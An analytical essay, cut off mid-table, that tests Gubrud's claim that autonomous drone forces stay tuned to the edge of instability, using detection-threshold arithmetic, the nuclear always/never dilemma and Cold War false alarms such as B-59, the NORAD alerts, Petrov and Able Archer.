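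A government could remove the difference by ordering its engineers to use the higher figure. It would then have to accept that its drones will sometimes wait for an attack that does come, and that it will lose 60 instead of 24. Israel accepted a loss of that kind in 1973, but Meir made the choice on the day, knowing what the Americans were likely to do. Engineers have to choose the figure months earlier, for a crisis nobody can yet describe, and their own commanders will judge them mainly on how many drones survive.

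## What tuning to the edge of instability means

A drone's sensors measure heat, radar echoes and movement, not the probability of an attack. Software can combine these measurements into a score that tends to be higher during an attack. Engineers who want drones to fire only when an attack is at least 78 percent likely have to translate that probability into a response threshold, the score at which the evidence is strong enough for the system to fire.

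Suppose the scores for harmless events follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for real attacks follow a curve of the same width with an average of 3. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. With a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the averages, the software fires at 6.7 percent of harmless events and misses 6.7 percent of attacks. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the misses to 2.3 percent but raises the false alarms to 15.9 percent. Raising it to 2 swaps those two percentages. With the same sensors and decision time, engineers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

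Gubrud expected the fear of missing an attack to keep this setting, on both sides, constantly tuned to the edge of instability.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear commanders have struggled with a similar choice for more than seventy years. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, described it to a US Senate committee as the always/never dilemma. He said a nuclear force must always be able to strike, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thought otherwise would have a reason to strike first. It must also never use a weapon by accident or without authority. A measure that serves one goal can harm the other. For example, letting junior commanders launch on their own authority could stop an enemy from disarming the country with a first strike, but it raises the risk that someone confused in battle will use a weapon.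 *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Scott Sagan's judgement that no organisation can fully meet both demands.

Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) proposed a way to calculate, for each of four American launch policies, the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that a failure in the warning and command system leaves the country unable to respond. The policies ranged from launch on impact, which waits for warheads to land, to launch on warning, which does not. The designers of a drone force face a similar choice between waiting for a hit and reacting to a sign of attack.

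The nuclear dilemma involves more than choosing a response threshold, because "never" also covers theft, rogue officers and dropped bombs. Some precautions against these barely reduce readiness. Feaver mentions devices that block a nuclear explosion unless the weapon has undergone the spin and altitude changes of its intended use. Drone engineers can also reduce both errors at once, mainly with better sensors. If a new radar raised the average attack score from 3 to 4, a threshold of 2 would make both error rates 2.3 percent. The trade-off applies to the uncertainty that remains after such improvements.

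Feaver told the senators that the best balance changes with technology and international politics, so governments have to keep adjusting it. War on the Rocks, a defence website, similarly notes that nuclear states have moved back and forth between delegating authority and keeping it at the top. This history supports Gubrud's expectation of constant tuning, but gives no reason to think the tuning must always move towards the edge.

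### From an alarm to a probability

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are. If one in every 1,000 suspicious events in calm times is an attack, software that uses a threshold of 1.5 and looks at each event once will probably raise the alarm for the attack, but also for about 67 of the 999 harmless events. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore only 1.4 percent.

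Averaging four independent looks halves the standard deviation and reduces both error rates to 0.13 percent. The software then raises only one or two false alarms per 1,000 events, and an alarm has a 43 percent chance of indicating a real attack.

In a crisis, an event is more likely to be an attack even before the sensors have measured it. If 50 events in 1,000 are attacks, a single look will raise the alarm for about 47 of them and for 63 harmless events, so the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is 42 percent.

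| Looks averaged | False alarms and misses (each) | Chance that an alarm is an attack, calm | Chance that an alarm is an attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.4% | 42% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 5.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.47% | 18% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 43% | 97% |

In the exchange between two forces of 100 drones, when each shot had a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, a commander who counted only his own losses did better to strike first if he thought an attack was more than 40 percent likely. If dispersal cut the chance of a kill, *k*, to 0.2, that threshold rose to 80 percent. During a crisis, the vulnerable force therefore fires after one look, and 58 of every 100 attacks it launches on such alarms are mistakes. The dispersed force can wait for a third look, after which 8 of every 100 attacks are mistakes.

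A threshold of 1.5 treats all alarms alike, although a score of 5 is much stronger evidence of an attack than a score of 1.6. Software that uses the exact score can do better. With these two curves, a single score of *x* multiplies the odds of an attack by e^(3*x* − 4.5). A score of 1.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and a score of 3 multiplies them by 90. Engineers can use this formula to find the score at which an attack becomes as likely as the commander requires.

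| *k* | Required probability of attack | Response threshold, calm | Response threshold, crisis | False alarms, crisis | Misses, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 4.26 | 2.94 | 0.16% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 3.67 | 2.35 | 0.95% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.07 | 1.75 | 4.0% | 11% |

The pressure that Gubrud described appears in the false-alarm rate. At *k* = 0.6, the crisis raises it from about 1 in 8,000 harmless events to 1 in 105, although the sensors are the same. In a crisis, a more vulnerable force with *k* = 0.9 raises 25 times as many false alarms as one with *k* = 0.2. But a commander's priorities can offset much of this. If *k* is 0.6 and he considers war itself as bad as losing another 100 drones, he requires a 78 percent probability of attack. His threshold in a crisis is then 2.90, almost the same as the dispersed force's.

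All these figures assume that the engineers know both curves. They can measure the curve for harmless events in peacetime, but they have to guess the curve for attacks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, raises this problem for nuclear warning, where developers would have to train software on simulated attacks because so few real ones exist. If the enemy lowered the average attack score from 3 to 2 by making its drones harder to detect, a threshold of 1.5 would miss 31 percent of attacks. Bringing the misses back to 6.7 percent would require a threshold of 0.5, and the software would then fire at 31 percent of harmless events. An engineer under orders to avoid defeat has a reason to lower the threshold in advance, in case the enemy has secretly made such an improvement.

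### How one side's haste affects the other

Looking takes time, and the opponent partly determines how much time there is. Suppose two swarms are so close that shots cross the gap in two seconds, and each look takes one second. Both start examining the same harmless event at the same moment. If each takes four looks before deciding, the chance that at least one fires is about 0.27 percent.

Now suppose side B changes its software to decide after one look. Its shots could land three seconds after the event, before side A has finished its fourth look. To be sure of launching before they arrive, A has to decide after two looks. This makes A's false alarms nearly thirteen times as common, although neither its sensors nor its intentions have changed. The chance that at least one side fires at the harmless event is now 8.3 percent, about thirty times what it was.

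B's haste also gives A more reason to suspect an attack. B now fires at 6.7 percent of harmless events, so in a crisis the probability that B is attacking, whether on purpose or by mistake, is about 11 percent instead of 5. If A's alarm sounds after one look, the probability of an attack is 64 percent instead of 42. This is one form of what Schelling called a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear adds to the other's.

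The Cold War idea of crisis instability already included the loss of time to check what is happening. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in a passage that Altmann and Sauer quote, considered weapons destabilising if they gave a state a reason to attack before it had time to collect reliable information.

The effect depends strongly on distance. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 100 metres in two seconds, so two swarms of one-way drones would have to be about that close to each other for the effect to occur. At one kilometre, each side would have twenty seconds, but a missile travelling at 500 metres a second would cross the same distance in two seconds.

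Horowitz suggests that faster software could also give leaders more time to think by recognizing a missile launch sooner. If A's computers needed a quarter of a second for each look, A could take four looks in the first second and still launch before B's shots arrived. The extra looks help only if each one provides independent evidence.

### A glint of sunlight

Most of these conditions appear together in Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two swarms in a severe political crisis, in which one swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame.

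Suppose the swarms face each other for 100 hours and each sees ten harmless flashes an hour. With one look and a threshold of 1.5, each side would raise about 67 false alarms. Four independent looks would reduce that to an average of 1.35, but each side would still have a 74 percent chance of raising at least one. Error rates that seem low for a single event are therefore much too high for a long confrontation.

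The looks are also unlikely to be independent, because a glint of sunlight that misleads an infrared camera will probably mislead it again a tenth of a second later. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's choice between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more, with either independent or correlated signals. If any two looks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four of them reduces the rate of each type of error to 2.9 percent, compared with 0.13 percent if they were independent. Even an unlimited number of looks would leave a rate of 1.7 percent. Adding a radar would help much more than adding camera frames, because sunlight does not produce a false radar echo. Similarly, the five American missile launches that a Soviet satellite system reported in 1983, described by Horowitz and colleagues, were one false alarm from one system, so they were much weaker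 evidence than five separate warnings.

A designer could also give the swarms in the scene two thresholds, so that the drones evade by scattering at a score of 1.5 and shoot only at 3.5. If the flash was harmless, the swarm loses little by scattering. However, Altmann and Sauer also list sudden movements by the other side among the false signs of attack. A swarm that scatters because of a glint makes such a movement, which the opponent's software then has to interpret. Evasion is safer if it looks unlike an attack, for instance if the drones always retreat towards their own coast.

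Whether a mistaken shot grows into a larger fight depends on the two sides' response gains. Fear of losing the whole force raises these gains and lowers the response thresholds, because a commander who believes that any drone left on the ground will be destroyed wants to launch early and to launch every drone. The edge of instability is therefore most dangerous when response thresholds are low and response gains are high.

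### Aircraft that are unstable by design

Engineers sometimes build an unstable machine on purpose and operate it safely. The F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, is aerodynamically unstable at subsonic speeds. If a gust pushes its nose up, the airflow tends to push the nose up further. The designers accepted this because it lets the aircraft turn more sharply and reduces drag. A flight computer keeps the aircraft steady by continually adjusting its control surfaces. The computer in the X-29, a more unstable research aircraft of the 1980s, could adjust them up to 40 times a second.

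Suppose an error in the angle of the nose grows by 10 percent every fortieth of a second. Without correction, it would become 45 times as large within a second. If the computer applies a correction equal to 20 percent of the error at each step, the error shrinks by 10 percent instead, and less than 2 percent of it is left after a second. Designers can choose the correction because they have measured in a wind tunnel how quickly the error grows.

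Between two robot forces, nobody has this control, because each side's engineers can set only their own half of the loop.

Controlling the whole loop still doesn't guarantee success. Saab's Gripen, another unstable fighter, crashed in 1989 and again in 1993 after the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's responses built up into growing oscillations. Saab could examine the crashes, revise the software and test it in the air, and the Gripen has now been in service for decades. Two hostile forces could not repeat their encounter under safe conditions.

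The comparison supports Gubrud's view that hostile designers have a harder task, but it shows a weakness in his claim about tuning. Aircraft designers chose instability because it improved performance, whereas a drone commander gains nothing from an unstable confrontation itself. He accepts a low threshold because he wants his force to survive, and if he can protect it another way, he has no reason to stay near the edge.

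### Forces that can afford to wait

This is the main objection to Gubrud's claim, and it predates the claim. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article that appeared in *Air Force Magazine*, Schelling argued for strategic forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flashed. A force that could survive an attack would also be less likely to start a war over a false alarm.

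A short wait can greatly reduce false alarms. If a force has time for four independent looks, its engineers can raise the threshold from 1.5 to 2.25. The force will still miss 6.7 percent of attacks, as it would with a single look at the lower threshold, but its false alarm rate will fall from 6.7 percent to about 3 in a million. Over the 1,000 flashes of the crisis described above, the chance of any false alarm is about 0.3 percent. In that example, the force needs to survive only three more seconds to get this improvement, although correlated sensors would make it much smaller.

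Horowitz applies similar reasoning to AI in nuclear forces. He argues that states confident of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second strike) have less reason to adopt AI that gains speed at the cost of reliability. This could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear operations. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said of a new nuclear-capable aircraft that he liked having "the man in the loop". Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including a long-range torpedo called Poseidon. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation more tempting because their forces are more vulnerable.

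Horowitz admits that the evidence is thin because armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in this area. His examples also fit other explanations. For example, he suggests that authoritarian rulers may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which could account for some of Russia's interest. He and his co-authors also linked vulnerable arsenals to risky automation in 2019, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the link.

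The Soviet system Perimeter shows that an automated system need not act quickly. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors that could detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If someone had activated it in a crisis and it detected an explosion, it would check for contact with the military leadership, then wait for a set period of between about fifteen minutes and an hour before the next step towards a launch. Accounts of Perimeter differ, and it may never have been fully deployed. As described, its response threshold was extremely high, because it needed several kinds of evidence and acted only after nuclear weapons had exploded. Its designers could allow the delay because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead.

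### Why the answer does not cover every force

A nuclear force can lose nearly all its weapons and still deter an attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a single surviving weapon could destroy a city, so even a small chance that one survives may be enough. But if only 10 of 100 drones survive, they probably cannot defend a coast. A nuclear submarine can also hide for months, while a patrol has to stay where it can see the enemy, and the enemy can usually see it there.

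Armed forces are also likely to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones, as Horowitz and colleagues expect. They would then be most cautious with the forces that already have the widest margin. Secure nuclear arsenals may even make smaller clashes more common, because each government may feel safe enough to take risks below the nuclear level. Glenn Snyder called this the stability-instability paradox in 1965.

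Fast conventional fighting could also reduce the margin of nuclear stability. Horowitz warns that leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours might prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or authorise lower commanders to use them. But he argues that nuclear war plans already assume that conventional fighting has gone badly, so a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This argument is weaker if conventional and nuclear forces rely on the same radars and communications, a complication he acknowledges.

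A conventional force can still have a margin. A commander with 200 drones might keep 180 hidden ashore and send 20 to patrol the strait. Even if a surprise attack destroyed the whole patrol, he would lose only a tenth of his force, so he could set the patrol's response threshold high and let it wait for clear evidence. This works only if the other 180 can reach the strait in time. If losing the patrol would let the enemy occupy a harbour within an hour, the reserve gives him little reason to wait.

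The fear of being struck first therefore does lower response thresholds, most strongly in a crisis between forces that are close together. The evidence does not support Gubrud's further claim that this pressure must keep both forces at the edge of instability. Forces can keep a wide margin if their owners can hide, disperse or quickly replace them, their designers use different kinds of sensors, and their government is willing to lose some drones by waiting.

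Some governments might choose the edge even without this fear. Schelling (1980) described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, and nobody knows exactly how great the risk of slipping is. A state can deliberately step onto the slope to frighten an opponent into giving way. If it creates a 1 percent risk of disaster every week, the cumulative risk reaches almost 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year. Horowitz and colleagues think that states might automate nuclear launch procedures, or threaten to, to gain this kind of advantage. Making forces harder to destroy would not prevent this, because the state wants its opponent to believe that it could lose control of events.

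Commanders in the field may also override a cautious setting. Feaver described a paradox of control in which tighter restrictions give subordinates a stronger incentive to evade them. A ministry might require 80 percent certainty before its drones fire, but a squadron commander who has just lost thirty drones while the software waited would have good reason to lower the threshold and might not tell the ministry.

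## Cold War cases in which people interrupted a military response

Gubrud claimed that people during the Cold War stopped or withheld military responses that warnings, plans or procedures called for. Such a decision is a human interruption. Gubrud named no cases, so the evidence for the claim has to come from historians and declassified documents. Several famous stories fit the claim less well than their reputation suggests, and one of the clearest cases is little known.

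### A submarine near Cuba, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how they repeatedly dropped signalling depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what signals its ships would use, but the submarine crews apparently never received the message. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, according to Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*). Documents published by the National Security Archive (2012) describe extreme heat and failing equipment on the Soviet submarines.

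Former officers disagree about what their orders allowed. Some recalled that only Moscow could authorize use of the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, remembered an admiral telling the captains that they could use it if an attack tore a hole in the hull.

Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, described the incident decades later. In his account, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but calmed down after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface. The popular version comes from Orlov's story but gives Arkhipov a larger part, saying that Savitsky wanted to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov refused. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Blanton's summary that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

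Arkhipov's only known public statement, which the National Security Archive found on a naval academy's website, describes a different moment of danger. The submarine had surfaced because its batteries were exhausted. An American aircraft then shone searchlights at the bridge, which blinded Savitsky, the captain, and left him briefly unable to give orders. Arkhipov feared that Savitsky would instinctively order an emergency dive. Once the submarine was underwater, he said, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it.

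A press report on these documents, which the National Security Archive also holds, notes that Arkhipov played down both his own role and the risk of a launch. He had a motive to make the incident sound less alarming, because he was angry that a journalist had published Orlov's story, which he saw as an attempt to defame Soviet officers.

The time available was either hours or a few seconds, depending on the witness. Both accounts rest on memory, and no document from 1962 shows which is right. Arkhipov probably calmed the shaken captain, Savitsky, but how close Savitsky came to firing is much less certain.

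### A telephone call in October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar system rated the warning as high-confidence and predicted that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Procedure required the duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre to start an emergency telephone conference, code-named NUCFLASH, with the defence secretary, the country's most senior general, and President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

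The officer considered making the call but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was already on a lower-level call. He described that day's alarm in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) and recalled wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

The evidence is unusually good because Odom wrote the memo within hours, for his own superior, and had no apparent reason to flatter the duty officer. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) drew attention to the incident. The officer withheld a call to three senior officials, which was still several steps away from any launch. Odom thought involving the president would have achieved little, since the president would have had only uncertain data.

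Two days later, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) reported that the cause was still undetermined and that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object seem less likely. A Senate investigation later attributed the false warning to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

### A simulated attack in November 1979

Five weeks later, staff were testing computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for attacks. Software simulating a Soviet attack passed into the live warning display, which then showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching.

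Officers followed the procedure for a possible mass attack. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of consultation. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

No single person stopped the response. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. In under six minutes, the conference judged the attack false and saw no need for the third level. These details come from a report by Harold Brown, the defence secretary, which Odom (1979) prepared for Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*. The State Department's *Telegram From the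 Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO also puts the time at under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident.

Popular accounts describe a larger military response than Brown reported to Carter. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went to the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and leaders "decided against retaliation". Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert of bombers and missiles. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. He was defending his own department, but his report was top secret and Carter could easily have checked it. On this evidence, no leader had to decide whether to retaliate.

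### A faulty chip in June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. Standing instructions required the duty controller to react to any sign of attack, so he sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains that SAC took these precautions even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground might not survive an attack.

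A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false displays. NORAD constantly checked the lines to other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

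Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarm for the Senate and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post had recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different figures. SAC's commander had the engines shut down. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded, the senior watch officer at the Pentagon ordered the president's emergency command aircraft to wait on the runway.

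A similar command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was still following the procedure for a threat assessment conference. It stayed in the air for several hours. The Pentagon ended the conference half an hour after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. On 6 June engineers reproduced the error while looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again.

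Officials recorded the June alarm in detail within days, and senators from both parties investigated it. The best-known story about it, from the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, is less certain. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

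The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the false missile warning phoned to Brzezinski to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about the right hour and a faulty computer chip produced numbers made of 2s and 0s, like the missile counts Brzezinski was given. In either case, reports from the sensors interrupted the response when Brzezinski was about to pass the warning on.

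### Petrov's report, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer at its control centre near Moscow was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer who knew the system well. He had to tell his superiors whether he believed the warning, and they would decide whether to pass it on to the country's leaders.

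Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that he distrusted the new satellites. An American missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but he had to give his judgement within minutes, before ground radars could have detected any warheads. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

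Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and several people above him could still have doubted a warning that he passed on. This weakens the common claim, repeated in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), that he alone stopped the Soviets from launching. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched missiles on the evidence of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in presenting its own system as safe, but the statement matches American practice.

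Most of what we know comes from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. His former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, confirmed the alarm, but no Soviet log is public. Petrov may well have averted a dangerous situation that night, since the leaders who would have received his warning already feared an American attack. But his report came too early in the chain of decisions for anyone to say that it prevented a war.

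### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised ordering a nuclear attack. American intelligence noticed that the Soviet military responded with unusual activity. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons on 24-hour alert in East Germany.

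The commander of the US Air Force in Europe asked his intelligence chief, General Leonard Perroots, whether to raise the alert of American forces, which would have been a common response. Perroots advised against it because he thought the evidence was too weak, and the alert level did not change. The exercise lasted several days, so he had hours or days to consider. A presidential advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and called his decision fortunate but ill-informed. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

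Historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. Nate Jones considers the danger serious, while Simon Miles and Vojtech Mastny have argued that Soviet leaders did not expect the exercise to turn into an attack. The aircraft alert is strong evidence that Soviet commanders took precautions, but it does not prove that anyone in Moscow was about to order a strike.

Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known at the time what he learned afterwards. More information might have led to a higher American alert, which Soviet commanders would probably have noticed.

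### What made interruption possible

| Case | Time for a decision | Means of checking | What people held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59 | Hours or seconds, depending on the witness | The view from the bridge | A dive, or a nuclear torpedo |
| October 1979 | Four or five minutes | Other radars | A call to senior officials |
| November 1979 | Under six minutes | Satellites and radars | A conference with the president |
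| June 1980 | Minutes | Satellites and radars | Take-off of bombers |
| Petrov | Minutes | Ground radars, but only later | A report of an attack |
| Perroots | Hours or days | Intelligence reports | A higher alert |

In nearly every case, people had at least a few minutes to intervene. The exception is Arkhipov's account of the searchlights, in which two men stood close together and one could speak to the other at once. The time available was already shrinking by 1983. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports that the Soviet Union could expect 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, but that the new Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes.

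In the American alarms, people recognized the error mainly by checking a second source of information. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, while radars tracked the missile itself. Suppose that each kind of sensor raises 78 false alarms a year at random times and that each alarm lasts six minutes. An officer who believed either kind would be misled 156 times a year. If he acted only when alarms of both kinds overlapped, he would be misled about once in seven years, and less often still if both had to show the same missiles.

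Knowledge of the wider situation also helped people question false alarms. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a missile attack. By the usual account, NORAD's deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York. A government is unlikely to bomb a city its leader is visiting, but no sensor measures that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension, though the National Security Archive describes relations that had worsened over the previous year.

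The American system did not launch anything unless people took further steps, so the missiles stayed in their silos if staff couldn't agree on what a screen meant. The early precautions, such as starting bomber engines, were also easy to reverse. The Soviet submarine B-59 was less well protected because it could not readily consult Moscow and its frightened captain had a nuclear torpedo on board.

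### The lesson for machines

Arms-control analysts conclude that people need enough time and authority to question a warning. Gubrud applied this lesson to autonomous weapons, as did Altmann and Sauer. The Arms Control Association applies it to nuclear forces and has long opposed plans to launch missiles before enemy warheads land.

In his essay for IEEE Spectrum, Gubrud recalled proposing human control as a fundamental principle at the first conference of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He argued that people need no scientific or legal justification to reject machine decisions to use violent force. Unlike that moral principle, his argument about stability depends on historical cases such as the events aboard B-59, because it assumes that people usually improve the outcome.

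Procedure partly explains the restraint during the American alarms. In November 1979 and June 1980, staff checked the warning against the sensors, as they were supposed to. A program that ignored any warning supported by only one kind of sensor would also have withheld a response. Only the officer in October 1979 clearly withheld a step that procedure required, and even he did so because a second radar showed nothing.

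The same program would also have rejected Petrov's satellite warning if its designers had required confirmation by radar, but they would have had to foresee the need. In June 1980, people recognised unexpected kinds of false data, including reports that missiles had already landed when the country was still intact. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronics had produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it". Brown credited both the duplicate warning paths and the judgement of the people who used them.

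### A selected sample

The known interruptions probably make human judgement look better than it is, because people mostly retell the successes. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defence forces tracked a Korean airliner that had strayed over their territory. They had about two hours to decide what to do, and the fighter pilot later said that he saw the aircraft's flashing lights. He fired on orders, and 269 people died. An American cruiser crew also acted on a mistaken belief when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

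Selection bias is even stronger in nuclear cases, because a failure to interrupt a response might have left few historians to record it. Many small successes are also missing from the record. NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980.

According to that investigation, which produced the fullest figures, staff held 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980. Four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference. None led to a missile attack conference, which the United States had never held.

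This is good evidence that the first stage rejected most false alarms, but four cases are too few to measure how reliable the second stage was. Even if each threat assessment had a 50% chance of sending a false warning up to the president, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four warnings stopped at the second stage. A conference with the president would also have given people another chance to find the mistake.

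### Sagan and the sceptics

Scott Sagan objected to the comfort officials took in "human safeguards". According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same false alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, for example, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one followed a track unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If similar launches had occurred during the November alarm, the satellites would have detected real missiles.

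In Sagan's view, officials blamed a chip or a wrong tape when the fault lay in how they had organised the system. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of money. The June false alarm came from a message meant to check that the lines worked, and NORAD staff could not see what their computer was sending to the other command posts. These details support Sagan's view. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such alerts were not rare and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

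The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought that American plans to launch while an attack was under way, which became established in the late 1970s, had eroded the older requirement to confirm that the attack was real. People may still make the decision under such a plan, but they have less time to discover a mistake.

Sceptics think the same cases were far from war. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed dozens of alleged close calls in 2017 and argued that human prudence and effective safeguards explain the absence of nuclear use better than luck does. Peter Huessy, who defends the American land-based missile force, writes in Warrior Maven that claims of a near miss in 1980 are greatly exaggerated, and points out that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had been in no way close to starting a nuclear war.

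The sceptics have the better evidence on the individual American alarms, since staff found the errors quickly and no decision to launch was near. But these alarms came outside any acute military crisis with the Soviet Union, and people are more likely to believe a warning when they already expect an attack. The alarms are therefore only weak evidence of how the same staff would have performed in October 1962. B-59 is the case closest to a real clash, but the evidence for it is the poorest.

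### Dangers that people caused

Soviet commanders sent nuclear torpedoes into a crisis zone, American officers dropped depth charges on B-59 without knowing what it carried, and heat and exhaustion made the submarine's crew more likely to misread the charges. No computer contributed to the danger. Replacing the officers with software would have removed Savitsky's fear, but it would also have removed Arkhipov's influence and made the orders written before departure matter even more.

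In 1983, too, much of the risk came from what leaders believed. The advisory board found that Soviet leaders suspected the United States of seeking decisive superiority that might allow a nuclear first strike. They would still have suspected this even if the satellite had made no errors and Petrov had never received the alarm.

People can also doubt a warning that is true. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the June alarm well could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy across the strait could exploit this doubt by triggering a false alarm every night for a week and attacking on the eighth night. The duty officer would probably respond to the real warning by first checking for a faulty chip.

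## Whether a person can interrupt systems that act in seconds

In most of the Cold War alarms, someone had at least a few minutes to doubt the warning. Gubrud's last premise is that machines that act faster than people can think remove that chance. The premise is true of only some engagements, because the time available differs greatly between weapons.

### How the seconds are spent

To stop an incoming weapon, a defender has to detect it, classify it as hostile, decide to shoot and fire, and the interceptor then has to reach it. Suppose he first sees the weapon at distance *D* and wants to hit it no closer than distance *d*. If the weapon travels at speed *v* and the interceptor at speed *u*, the longest he can wait before firing is

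(*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u*

The table applies this to five weapons, using assumed round numbers rather than real specifications. The last column subtracts ten seconds for detection and classification.

| Incoming weapon | First seen at | Speed | Hit no closer than | Longest wait before firing | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | 500 m | 30 m/s | 50 m | 15 s | 5 s |
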